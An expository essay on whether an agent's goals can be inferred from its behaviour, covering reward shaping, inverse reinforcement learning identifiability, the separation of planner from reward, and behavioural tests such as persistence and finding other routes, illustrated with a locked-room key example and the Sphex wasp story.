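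Watching the agent's mistakes doesn't help either. Suppose it sometimes slips, but less often when a slip would lose more value. When the agent has the key in the locked room, going through the door is worth 1, and waiting one step first is worth 0.9. The potential of 0.5 lowers those values to 0.5 and 0.4. The gap is 0.1 in both cases, so the agent waits equally often. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this holds generally, so even unlimited data about an agent of this kind leave the potential undetermined.

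They also describe data that would reveal it. Suppose a noisy judge compares short pieces of a run, such as "picks up the key" and "does nothing", and we learn exactly how often the judge prefers each one. The first piece scores 0.45 with the potential and 0 without it, because it ends before the later deduction. In principle, such comparisons determine the reward of every possible move. So a system that could answer questions about fragments of its own runs might reveal a desire that its choices never would. But this assumes that its answers come from the same reward function as its choices, which needs separate evidence.

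Another way to remove the ambiguity is to require that goals score only states, not actions, so that a goal cannot include a penalty for leaving a state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that, under this rule and some strict conditions, one inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovers the true reward up to an added constant. If rewards may also depend on actions, the ambiguity returns. The rule is convenient, but an observer has to assume it because the data don't establish it.

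### Wanting the key or knowing what it is worth

So far the comparison has been between finished policies. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proves that, for a standard kind of learner, the two agents also learn in the same way, even though one gets a treat for every key and the other doesn't.

The learner in question uses Q-learning. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking that action there and acting well afterwards. After each step it compares the old estimate with what it has just found out:

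error = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward the learner received, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. It then moves the estimate by a fixed fraction α of the error.

Suppose two such learners are in the locked room. The first receives the rewards with the potential of 0.5 and starts with a table of zeros. The second receives only the original rewards, but its table starts with 0.5 for every action taken while holding the key. Both pick up the key and go through the door.

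- **Picking up the key.** The first learner's error is 0.45 + 0 − 0 = 0.45. The second gets no reward but expects 0.5 from its new position, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45.
- **Going through the door.** The first learner's error is 0.5 + 0 − 0 = 0.5. The second gets the full reward of 1 but had already expected 0.5, so its error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The general proof is the same calculation with letters. The second learner's entries start out higher than the first's by Φ(s). Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it doesn't affect which action gives the maximum. The higher entries therefore add γΦ(s′) to the second learner's error and subtract Φ(s), which is exactly the extra reward the first learner gets. Both learners make the same correction, so the gap between their tables stays at Φ(s) and the argument applies again on the next step.

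This shows that they learn the same things from the same experiences. To show that they also act alike, Wiewiora assumes that the learners choose actions using only the differences between the entries for a state, so adding 0.5 to every entry for that state doesn't affect their choices. Most common rules for choosing actions meet this condition, including always taking the best-looking action, usually taking it but occasionally moving at random, and choosing better-looking actions with higher probability.

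We could naturally say that the first learner wants keys and that the second believes keys are useful. But nobody could tell which learner was which by watching them, even if they watched every run from the first to the last.

The way engineers choose potentials hints at this. Klassen notes that the ideal potential for a state is the best return available from it. In the locked room, that is 1 for holding the key and 0.9 for the starting position. Every step of the best route then earns exactly 0 and every avoidable delay earns less, so the learner can judge each move immediately. The best "desire for keys" to build in matches what keys are worth as a means, which moves an instrumental value from the learner's estimates into its rewards.

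The equivalence holds under narrower conditions than the paper's title suggests. Both learners must have the same learning rate and experiences, and their initial tables must differ by exactly the potential. Wiewiora proves the equivalence for Q-learning and states that the proof extends to related methods such as Sarsa. For continuous states, where no table can list every case, Wiewiora offers only an analogy and leaves the analysis to future work. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence for arbitrary learning rules or for neural networks. In a network, changing one estimate usually changes others too, so a network trained with a bonus for keys could end up behaving differently from one that started with high estimates of their value. Wiewiora's result therefore proves that wanting a subgoal and knowing its worth can produce the same behaviour, but not that they always do.

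It also matters who controls the bonus, because the two learners are indistinguishable only while the first keeps receiving it. Suppose both learners have finished training, always take the best-looking action and correct half of each error, and the programmers then switch the bonus off. The second learner never received it, so nothing changes for that learner. The first now gets less reward than it expected for picking up the key, and on its second run after the change, it waits at the start for four steps before going for the key.

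### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Everything above assumes that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were thinking about people, who are systematically irrational, but the mathematics applies to any policy.

They treat behaviour as the result of two parts. The reward function R represents what the agent wants, and the planner p turns those wants into a policy. The planner includes the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, given the right planner. They prove this by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

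McGregor and colleagues found that every system can be interpreted as an optimal agent if we invent an environment in which its policy succeeds. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is different because they keep the environment fixed and allow the agent to be incompetent. They give three pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy.

| Planner | Reward function | As a description of the key policy |
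|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces this policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and moves by rote |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the policy takes, 0 for any other | It wants to make exactly the moves it makes |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the policy takes, 0 for any other | It wants to make any other move and always fails |

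Reversing both the planner and the reward function also leaves behaviour unchanged. If a planner p pursues a reward function R, define −p as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. Then −p given −R does exactly what p does given R, because the two minus signs cancel. If the key policy can be described as an excellent planner rewarded for reaching the goal, it can equally be described as a planner that is rewarded for staying away from the goal and minimises its reward.

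Preferring the simplest hypothesis, the usual response to having too many, does little to rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. We can get π by running the shortest program that produces a pair fitting π, and a few more lines turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. So each of those pairs is at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair that fits π. Reversing a pair also takes only a few lines. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that counting running time as well as length makes little difference.

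The other half of their argument is that the intended pair, the one people would find reasonable, is much more complicated than the degenerate ones. They offer this as a conjecture, without proof. Their evidence is that human biases are messy. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of a person would have to separate how much of each price came from bias and how much from a liking for chocolate. People disagree about such things, and sometimes one person's own judgments conflict. The conjecture is plausible for people but much less so for the key policy, where "plans the quickest route and wants the goal" may be about as short as any description gets.

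### Whether the strange planners deserve an answer

The natural objection is that nobody seriously believes in a perfectly perverse planner. Physics allows similarly contrived descriptions, such as a universe that began as an empty void and obeys a single law listing everything that will ever happen, yet few physicists would conclude from this that simplicity is no use in finding laws.

This objection is strong against the indifferent and greedy planners. Both contain a complete copy of the policy, so, like Dennett's lectern, they fit any behaviour without predicting anything new. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so there is nothing left to predict, and the only open question is how to divide the policy into wants and abilities. An observer still working out what the policy will do next can reject these pairs as useless, but that does not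 show that they are false.

The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because it predicts just as well as the original. An observer who works out the quickest way to the goal, and then describes it as the worst way of avoiding the goal, will be right about every new room. The extra minus signs make the reversed pair a little longer. If they add ten bits, and each bit halves a hypothesis's weight, the odds against the reversed pair are about 1,000 to 1. However, lengths depend on the programming language, and changing the language can shift them by far more than ten bits. Training doesn't distinguish the two descriptions either, because it scores only what the policy does, and they agree on that.

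In reply to the objection, Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people rule out such planners, and often agree when they do, but argue that they can't have learned to do this just by watching behaviour. People must share what the paper calls normative assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One of these is Dennett's rule that observers should attribute to a system the desires it ought to have. The reply seems correct, but it supports scepticism less than it may appear to, because the very weak assumption that the planner does better than chance at getting what it wants is enough to exclude the reversed pair.

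How much this matters depends on what the description is for. According to *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Dennett uses his stance to predict a system, whereas we assign preferences to find out what would satisfy them. Calling the policy perverse doesn't make predictions of where it will go next any worse, but someone who relied on that description to give the policy what it wanted would do the exact opposite of what they should.

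A weak assumption doesn't settle every case, as Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her reward functions in these two explanations are exact opposites, yet she acts sensibly in both. We could tell these explanations apart by showing her Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she would still act sensibly after seeing them.

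The same difficulty arises for a policy that fetches a useless key in an unlocked room. One observer says that it plans perfectly and puts a value of 0.2 on keys. Another says that it wants only the goal but has a quirk in its planning that makes it collect keys. If the quirk is a fixed habit, such as always picking up a key within two steps, the two accounts predict different behaviour when the key is further away. But the second observer can keep extending the quirk to fit each new result, until the policy is said to collect keys exactly when a value of 0.2 would justify the trip. The two accounts then predict the same behaviour everywhere, and having the quirk is equivalent to wanting keys. The second observer can't do this if they agree at the start to treat the policy as a competent planner, or to specify the habit before testing it. Any difference between their accounts of the policy's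 goals should then show up in some room, apart from differences in units or in potentials that cancel out.

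## Differences that show only in a changed environment

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.5 the first time it picks up the key, and this reward is never taken back. Reaching the goal still gives 1, and γ is still 0.9. In every locked room, this agent behaves exactly like one rewarded only for reaching the goal. The two behave differently in the first unlocked room, so the difference in their rewards does affect behaviour.

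### A bonus the agent keeps

The table compares three agents. The first is rewarded only for reaching the goal. The second also gets a bonus of 0.5 for picking up the key. The third gets the same bonus but loses 0.56 when it uses the key. Discounted back to the moment of pick-up, that loss is 0.5, so it cancels the bonus.

| What the agent does | Goal only | Bonus kept | Bonus repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
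| Locked room: key, then door | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Locked room: nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlocked room: straight to the goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlocked room: key, then door | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

All three take the key in the locked room. In the unlocked room, the agent that keeps its bonus makes the detour because 1.4 is more than 1. The other two walk straight to the goal.

An agent's behaviour in locked rooms reveals very little about the size of a kept bonus. The agent takes the key whenever the bonus plus 0.9 is greater than 0, so any bonus above −0.9 produces the same behaviour. The agent might value a key at 100, or it might value one at −0.8 and take it only to reach the goal.

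In the unlocked room, the extra step to get the key lowers the return by 0.1, so within this range only agents with a bonus above 0.1 stop for it. An agent with a bonus of 0.05 walks past the key there, but would stop for it in a longer room where the goal is eleven steps away, because an extra step then lowers the return by only about 0.035. Seeing a policy skip the key in a single unlocked room therefore doesn't show that it places no value on keys.

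### Reward now or reward later

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that people's decision rules depend on the conditions they face, so a model fitted to their behaviour under one government policy can fail under another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, take this as a reason to look for the rewards behind an agent's policy, since copying the policy doesn't help once conditions change.

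The agent in the study gets a little extra reward for varying its choices, so it takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. An observer who knows how much the agent values variety can use these frequencies to work out how much better one action is than another. In the locked room, waiting a step before taking the key reduces the goal-only agent's reward by 0.09 and that of the agent with the kept bonus by 0.14, so the second agent waits less often.

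Even this is not enough to recover the reward function. Let v(s) be the return that the agent can expect from state s onwards. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any observed policy π in one environment, an observer can choose v freely, and exactly one reward function then makes π optimal and v correct:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the expected v of the next state)

Here λ measures how much the agent values variety. Suppose a goal-only agent in the locked room slips so rarely that the extra reward for variety hardly matters. If the observer sets the value of having the key to 1, the formula gives the familiar rewards of 0 for taking the key and 1 for going through the door. If the observer sets it to 0, the formula gives 0.9 for taking the key, 0 for going through the door and −0.1 for each step the agent waits with the key. In the second account, the agent's aim is to get the key,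 and it goes through the door only to avoid losing reward while holding it.

Both accounts fit because behaviour depends on the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of what follows, and the observer can move reward from one to the other without changing the sum. Counting the unknowns also shows that the policy doesn't determine the rewards. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state.

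*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to much more general sets of states and actions, and identifies another gap. Rewards for situations that the policy never reaches can be anything. For example, a policy trained in locked rooms never walks through a door empty-handed, so its behaviour there is consistent with any reward for doing so.

### What a second environment adds

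Suppose an observer watches two agents with the same reward function but different discount rates, or with the same reward function but in environments where actions have different effects. Each agent's policy gives a formula for the rewards in terms of that agent's unknown values v. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for every state and action. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough and some reward function fits both policies, these equations determine the reward function up to an added constant.

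"Enough" means that adding constants is the only way to alter both sets of values that changes the two formulas by the same amount. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. With n states there are 2n unknown values, and the observer needs 2n − 1 independent equations. The missing equation corresponds to the constant.

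The locked and unlocked rooms fail this test. If there are three states (empty-handed, holding the key and at the goal) and three actions (reaching for the key, trying the door and waiting), and the goal's reward comes from being there, the test requires five independent equations. The two rooms supply only four. They leave the repaid bonus undetermined, since it changes nothing in either room.

If the unlocked room is replaced with one where the door is open and the key is stuck to the wall, the new room and the locked room together give five independent equations, enough for the observer to determine the rewards. This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' proof that a bonus that is later taken away never changes the best policy in any environment, because their bonus is for ending up with the key, so tugging at a stuck key earns nothing. Cao and colleagues attach rewards to actions, whatever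 the result. Under their scheme, an agent that gets 0.45 for reaching, and loses it only after it has the key, would tug at the stuck key forever. Cao and colleagues' theorem therefore identifies the reward only if the observer already knows that rewards attach to actions and not to results.

Changing the agent's patience can replace changing the room. By Rolland and colleagues' test, two agents with different discount rates are enough, even if both only ever see the locked room. This is hard to use on a trained policy because nobody can directly change its discount rate. A second policy could be trained with a different rate, but the two might not end up with the same goals.

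A deadline is easier to arrange. Cao and colleagues show that one environment can be enough if the agent knows when the run will end, its rewards don't change over time, and the observer knows what it receives at the end. In a room without chance events, where the agent can wait at the start and reach every state within d steps, a run of d + 1 steps is long enough. For the locked room, that means three steps. With one step left, an agent without the key can no longer reach the goal, so expected future reward can't explain a preference for grabbing the key.

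Rolland and colleagues tried the two-environment method on simulated agents. They generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and all of them passed the test. They also used a grid of 100 squares where a random move replaced the agent's intended one 40 per cent of the time in one version and 20 per cent in the other. The reward they recovered matched the true one up to a constant. The simulated agents were exactly the kind the method assumes, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show that trained networks behave this way.

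Some rewards cannot be identified, however many environments the observer uses. Suppose the room has a lamp that switches on and off by itself. An agent that enjoys the light behaves just like one that doesn't, because neither can control the lamp. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward function is never fully identifiable when part of the environment changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. In their model of a firm's investments, where productivity changes in this way, identifying the reward required 799 independent equations, but they found only 552. Adding a light switch to the room could reveal the preference for light, because it would give the agent control of the lamp.

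Predicting an agent's behaviour may not require knowing its full reward function. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which observations from two environments are enough to predict optimal behaviour in a third: watching an agent in the third must add no further information about the reward. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent about. Observing four agents under different winds left the reward unidentifiable, but it was enough to find the best policy for a new wind. When the exact reward cannot be recovered, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly looks for one that leads a player to respond to an opponent as the true reward would.

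### Choosing which rooms to watch

An experimenter who can design the environments can learn much faster than one who has no choice over them. Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can choose where every action leads, a small, logarithmic number of experiments determines a reward function over states as fully as behaviour allows. If only certain environments are available, choosing the most informative one each time does nearly as well as the best possible plan.

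The key room shows why so few experiments can be enough. An observer can rig the unlocked room so that picking up the key permanently shuts the door with probability p. Fetching the key is then worth the bonus plus 0.9(1 − p), so the agent fetches it only if the bonus exceeds 0.1 + 0.9p. An agent with a bonus of 0.5 leaves the key at p = 0.5 but takes it at p = 0.25 and p = 0.375. These three tests place the bonus between about 0.44 and 0.55. Each further test halves the range, so ten tests in total would locate any bonus between 0.1 and 1 to within a thousandth.

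No experiment can rule out the possibility that an agent gets the same reward whatever happens. Such an agent has no reason to prefer any action, so it might by chance do exactly what an agent with a goal would do. Amin and Singh therefore do not require their method to recognise these agents. That seems reasonable, since such an agent would have to behave with perfect consistency by accident.

The choice of environment also matters when people teach a reward function to a machine. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same kinds of square in different layouts. Teaching in the first grid produces a reward that works in both, but a reward taught only in the second can fail in the first. Even unlimited feedback in the second grid leaves the reward ambiguous, because the choices that would resolve the ambiguity never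 arise in that layout.

### How far apart the candidates can be

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that rewards that fit the same training behaviour are not guaranteed to give even roughly the same results in slightly different environments.

In their example, an agent moves around a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to land on the square directly to the right or on either of the two diagonal squares on that side. The same happens in the other three directions. One reward function gives 1 for landing on any of the three squares to the right and −1 for any of the three to the left. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Under both, trying to go right earns 1 on average, trying to go left earns −1, and trying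 to go up or down earns 0, so an agent's behaviour on the slippery grid could not show which reward function it has. On a dry grid, where every move goes where the agent intends, an agent with the first reward function goes right and an agent with the second goes left.

The general result covers any change in the dynamics, even a slight change in a single state. Some pairs of reward functions that fit the original behaviour are as far apart in the new environment as Skalse and Abate's measure allows, so they rank policies in opposite orders.

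A change in patience can do as much damage, as with the impatient agent that kept its key for ever, and even a tiny change can be enough. Suppose the key in the unlocked room has a potential of 20, calculated for γ = 0.9. An agent with a discount rate of 0.89 then gets about 1.82 from keeping the key and only 1 from going straight to the goal. The larger the potential, the smaller the change in patience needed to make the agent keep the key.

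These worst-case results show that training behaviour can't rule out a drastic reversal, not that training tends to produce agents that would reverse. Skalse and Abate also point out that some of the results no longer apply if the observer can restrict the possible rewards. This happens to the theorems about changed dynamics if rewards depend only on the state and the action, and to those about discounting if only one kind of move can earn a reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly narrows the candidates by favouring rewards that are sparse (zero almost everywhere) or have another simple structure. For the key policy, though, such a restriction can presuppose the answer, because an observer who allows only one rewarded move has ruled out a goal together with a kept bonus before watching any behaviour.

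Experiments are needed to find out which of the candidates training produces. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents in mazes to pursue objects of a particular colour and shape, then puts two objects in the maze and counts how often the agents choose each. It tries to predict these choices from the agents' training history, using a few hidden quantities that change during training much as associations do in psychologists' models of animal learning. A reliable model of this kind would give an observer reasons to favour one candidate reward over another that can't be found in the training record alone.

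### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

So far, the observer has known how the environment works and assumed that the agent knows it too. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) instead assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise. They ask how well the agent's behaviour in training predicts its choices when its beliefs about cause and effect are uncertain.

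Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments with the goal of curing as many patients as possible. It knows from training exactly how often each treatment works and how the results vary with blood pressure. It then has to treat patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only two in five training patients had. Which treatment will it choose?

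In this example, the treatments are A and B, and there are five equally common types of patient. Two types already had the new blood pressure in training. B cures both, while A cures only one. The other three had a different blood pressure in training, so the data don't show how either treatment would work on them at the new one.

| What the AI believes about the other three types | Cured by A | Cured by B | Choice |
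|---|---|---|---|
| B would cure two of them, and A none | 20% | 80% | B |
| A would cure all three, and B none | 80% | 40% | A |

Both sets of beliefs fit everything the AI saw and did in training, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The patients with known results give B a lead over A of 20 percentage points, measured across the whole population. The unknown 60 per cent could widen this lead or more than reverse it, so the AI believes B could be anywhere from 40 points worse than A to 80 points better.

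Bellot and colleagues give a general test for this kind of change. In a simple case like this one, an observer can rule out an option only if its known disadvantage is larger than the share of cases with no relevant evidence. More experience helps by shrinking that share. An AI that has learned the effects of its choices in several environments is more predictable than one that has learned them in only one. But if the AI learns that something has changed and nobody knows how it changed, an observer can't use the AI's past behaviour to rule out any option.

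The locked rooms are an extreme case of the same problem, because none of them had an open door and so none provides relevant evidence. Even an observer who knows that the policy cares only about the goal can't use the locked rooms to predict whether it will fetch the key when the door is open, because that depends on whether the policy believes it can get through an open door without the key.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions one at a time. If the AI's beliefs about its training environment are slightly wrong, B could be about 55 points behind in the worst case, rather than 40. The AI might instead pursue something correlated with health. If at least 90 per cent of the patients who get well also count as well by the AI's own standard, B could be up to 64 points behind on that standard. If the observer knows nothing about how the two standards are related, there are no limits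 and the AI could make any choice.

These limits describe what behaviour alone can establish, because they allow for every causal explanation that fits the data, however far-fetched. Bellot and colleagues show that the limits tighten if the observer knows enough about the mechanism to rule out certain hidden common causes of blood pressure and recovery.

### What the theorems take for granted

The identification theorems assume that the agent has the same reward function in every environment. This assumption is partly testable. If a policy took the key when the risk of the door slamming was one half but left it when the risk was one quarter, no fixed bonus would explain both choices. An observer could still explain them by letting the key's value depend on the room. But then each room has its own rewards, Cao and colleagues' first theorem applies to each room separately, and nothing the observer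 learns in one room carries over to another.

The theorems also assume that the agent chooses well, or at least makes mistakes in a way the observer understands. Suppose one agent values keys at 0.001 and another at −0.001, and both choose with some randomness. They behave almost identically, so a slight error about the randomness could make the observer get the sign of the preference wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models of noisy choice all have this weakness. Considering only large rewards doesn't solve the problem, because adding the same large repaid bonus to both agents' rewards makes those rewards large without making the agents any easier to tell apart. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent plans, the ambiguity between planner and reward returns in full.

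Arghal and colleagues add that identifying a goal by experiment also requires the experimenter to be able to observe everything relevant and the agent to generalise perfectly to new environments. Perfect generalisation is especially doubtful for a policy trained only in locked rooms. When such a policy fetches a useless key in a room with an open door, it may be pursuing a bonus or simply failing to generalise.

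The slamming door can help separate these explanations. With a kept bonus of 0.5, the agent should stop fetching the key once the risk of being shut out passes about 44 per cent. An agent that wants only the goal, and believes it can't get through without a key, should keep fetching it until being shut out is certain.

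## Persistence and finding another way when the usual one is blocked

Long before neural networks, psychologists and philosophers looked for goals by putting obstacles in a creature's way. They relied on two signs: persistence, which is continuing towards an outcome after setbacks, and substitution of means, which is reaching the same outcome by another route if the usual one is blocked. In the locked room, an experimenter could test for persistence by knocking the key away each time the policy reaches for it, and for substitution by pushing a crate across the usual path. Both tests give good evidence about how a system controls its behaviour, but much weaker evidence about whether it is serving a task or a goal of its own.

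### From Romeo to the torpedo

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo with iron filings. The filings fly straight to a magnet, and Romeo goes straight to Juliet if nothing stands between them. If someone covers the magnet with a card, the filings press against the card and stay there instead of going round its edge. If a wall blocks Romeo, he climbs it or finds a way round. Romeo can vary his path indefinitely to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and whether they arrive depends on luck. James took this choice of means to a future end as the mark of a mind.

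The psychologist Edward Tolman wanted a definition of purpose that an observer could apply without guessing at private thoughts. In *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), he called behaviour purposive if the animal keeps at it until it reaches some end, tries alternatives when it fails, and comes to prefer the more efficient ones. He called this readiness to learn "docility". In a 1930 experiment by D. A. Macfarlane, rats that had learned to swim through a flooded maze still found their way when a raised floor let them wade, although wading takes quite different movements. They had evidently learned a route to the food and not just a series of strokes.

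Tolman's definition is harder for trained policies to meet than James's. Many policies stop learning when training ends, so they can get round an obstacle only if they already have another route or can adapt within a single run.

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow extended the idea to machines in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. Their central concept was negative feedback, in which a system's distance from its goal guides its next action so as to reduce that distance. For example, a target-seeking torpedo uses signals from the target ship to keep correcting its course. A snake's strike at a frog doesn't involve negative feedback, because it ends before the snake can correct it.

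"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) described a goal as a final state in which the system has a definite relation to another object, as a torpedo does when it hits a ship. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected in 1959 that a cat may crouch at a mouse hole with no mouse in it, so its behaviour has no object to relate to. The natural fix is to define the goal as what the behaviour would achieve in suitable conditions. An observer then has to test the cat at several holes, including some with mice in them.

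### A ball and a thermostat

A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom. If someone nudges it, it comes back, and it will roll around a pebble. In a loose sense, the ball persists and finds other routes, but hardly anyone thinks it has a goal.

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel discussed such cases in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and in the later lectures *Teleology Revisited* (1977). He accepted persistence and a variety of routes as marks of a goal-directed system, but also required that the system reach or keep its goal because a change in one part causes a compensating change in another. The two parts must be independent, meaning that the laws of nature alone would allow either to vary without the other. In a heated house, the room can be cold while the furnace is off, and only a working thermostat makes the furnace respond to the temperature. In the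 bowl, the ball's position on the slope determines the force that pulls it back, so no separate part compensates.

This excludes the ball, but whether two quantities are independent depends on what the observer treats as given. An observer who takes the thermostat's wiring as given, along with the laws of physics, can also derive the furnace's state from the room's temperature. Nagel's condition therefore works only once people agree which connections belong to the mechanism and could have been different. James's test also excludes the ball, and is simpler. If someone builds a ridge halfway down the bowl, the ball comes to rest behind it, even if the ridge has a gap an inch away.

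The thermostat does better on persistence. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. But if someone disconnects the heater, the thermostat only keeps calling for heat. It can't shut the window or light a fire. A house with a backup heater would pass this test, but only because an engineer foresaw the failure and installed the backup.

### The wasp that repeats itself

Cognitive scientists often cite digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* as animals that seem purposeful until someone tests them. A female paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. In the popular version of the story, she does this forty times without pulling the cricket straight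 in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routine, and Dennett retold the story over about thirty years.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote back through a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge to the French naturalist Henri Fabre. Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony saw through the trick after a few attempts. Wooldridge's probable source also described, in the same paragraph, a second wasp that broke the loop, but Wooldridge left it out.

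The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test around 1900, and Baerends, Teschner and Brockmann did so in more careful studies of wasps later in the twentieth century. The table gives the results Keijzer collected.

| Experimenter | Wasps | Result of moving the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex*, several colonies | Forty repetitions by one wasp; in another colony, wasps dropped the inspection after a few |
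| The Peckhams, 1900 | One American *Sphex* | Dragged the prey straight in after four, four and seven repetitions on different days |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repetitions, then dragged it in |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Three or four repetitions at most |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex* | Twelve repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the loop, five stopped searching and four did not finish for other reasons |

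Even the repeated visits are not always pointless, and an experimenter who calls them useless may not know what they are for. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so they come out head first and ready to grab the prey. To skip the visit, these wasps would have to learn a new way to turn. Brockmann thought that going back in was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck in the burrow.

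Other parts of the wasps' behaviour respond closely to results. Baerends built nests of plaster and changed the number of caterpillars inside. The amount of food and the size of the larva that a wasp found on her inspection affected how much she brought for the rest of the day and even the next. One of Teschner's wasps, on a steep sandy slope, lost her caterpillar six times as she turned round at the entrance. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle, held it above the hole with her legs while she turned, and got it in.

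Persistence on its own is poor evidence of a goal. People cite the wasp that fetched the cricket forty times as proof of mindlessness, and a policy that walks into the same crate forty times gives no better evidence of a goal. Better evidence would be the policy trying something else after the third attempt, or stopping when the crate could not be moved and there was no way round it.

One failure also proves little, because the same wasp can be rigid about the order of her steps and flexible about how much food she collects. An experimenter's conclusion about the wasp therefore depends on which step they happened to interrupt.

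### A stored answer for every obstacle

Suppose a programmer gives the key policy a table listing the right move for every square in every arrangement of crates. The policy would go round any crate, and an observer could not distinguish it from one that works out a route from the layout of the room. If getting round obstacles is a sign of purpose, a policy that only looks up its moves shows that sign too.

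One response is to test the system with an obstacle that isn't in the table. This defeats any particular table, but the programmer can always write a longer one, and a planner will also fail if its model of the room leaves something out, such as a trapdoor. A better response is that the table grows rapidly with the number of possible obstacles. With ten places where a crate may or may not stand, there are 1,024 arrangements, and with thirty there are more than a billion. Nobody could store an answer for every mishap in a building project. If a system of limited size copes with a great many obstacles it never met in training, it very probably contains something that works out which actions lead to the outcome.

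Dennett and the realists would again disagree about whether the table itself has a goal. Its behaviour would largely satisfy Dennett, while a realist could say that the programmer did the planning.

### What obstacles can separate

In the locked room, a policy that has learned only "three squares right, two up, grab" fails if someone moves the key. A policy that takes the key wherever it is, and gets around any obstacles, is sensitive to the outcome. The two policies behave differently, and testing them in a few rearranged rooms would usually reveal the difference.

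Obstacles can also help to show which outcome the behaviour is fitted to. Suppose a lever one step away now opens the door, and the key is two steps away. Pulling the lever and going through the door is worth 0.9, while fetching the key and going through is worth 0.81. A policy that values only the goal pulls the lever. If it also keeps a bonus of 0.5 for picking up the key, as in the previous section, the key route is worth 0.81 + 0.45 = 1.26, so it fetches the key. If a competent policy abandons the key for the lever, then, it placed little or no value on the key for its own sake.

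But pulling the lever doesn't show why the policy goes through the door. Reaching the goal may be its final goal, or it may be good at carrying out tasks and have been assigned this one. When the assigned task is to reach the goal, both kinds of policy will go round crates, pull levers and look for spare keys, so adding obstacles, however ingenious, won't tell them apart.

The policy trained in locked rooms had an "assignment" only in the sense that a single task was built into its training signal. A language model takes its tasks as written instructions, so an experimenter can change the task on every run while keeping the room the same.

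### Long tasks and wanting

In the essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares uses persistence and substitution to argue that, for an AI, succeeding at long tasks is nearly the same thing as wanting "in the behaviorist sense". This is the sense in which the blender that fetched its own apples would want to blend them.

The argument starts from the fact that the world is too large for anyone to foresee every problem in a long task, such as a large engineering project. A system that switched to a new target after each setback would seldom finish. One that finishes reliably must keep returning to the same target despite obstacles, which is what Soares means by "wanting". For example, a chess program that wins however its opponent plays is steering the board towards checkmate, as if it had that goal.

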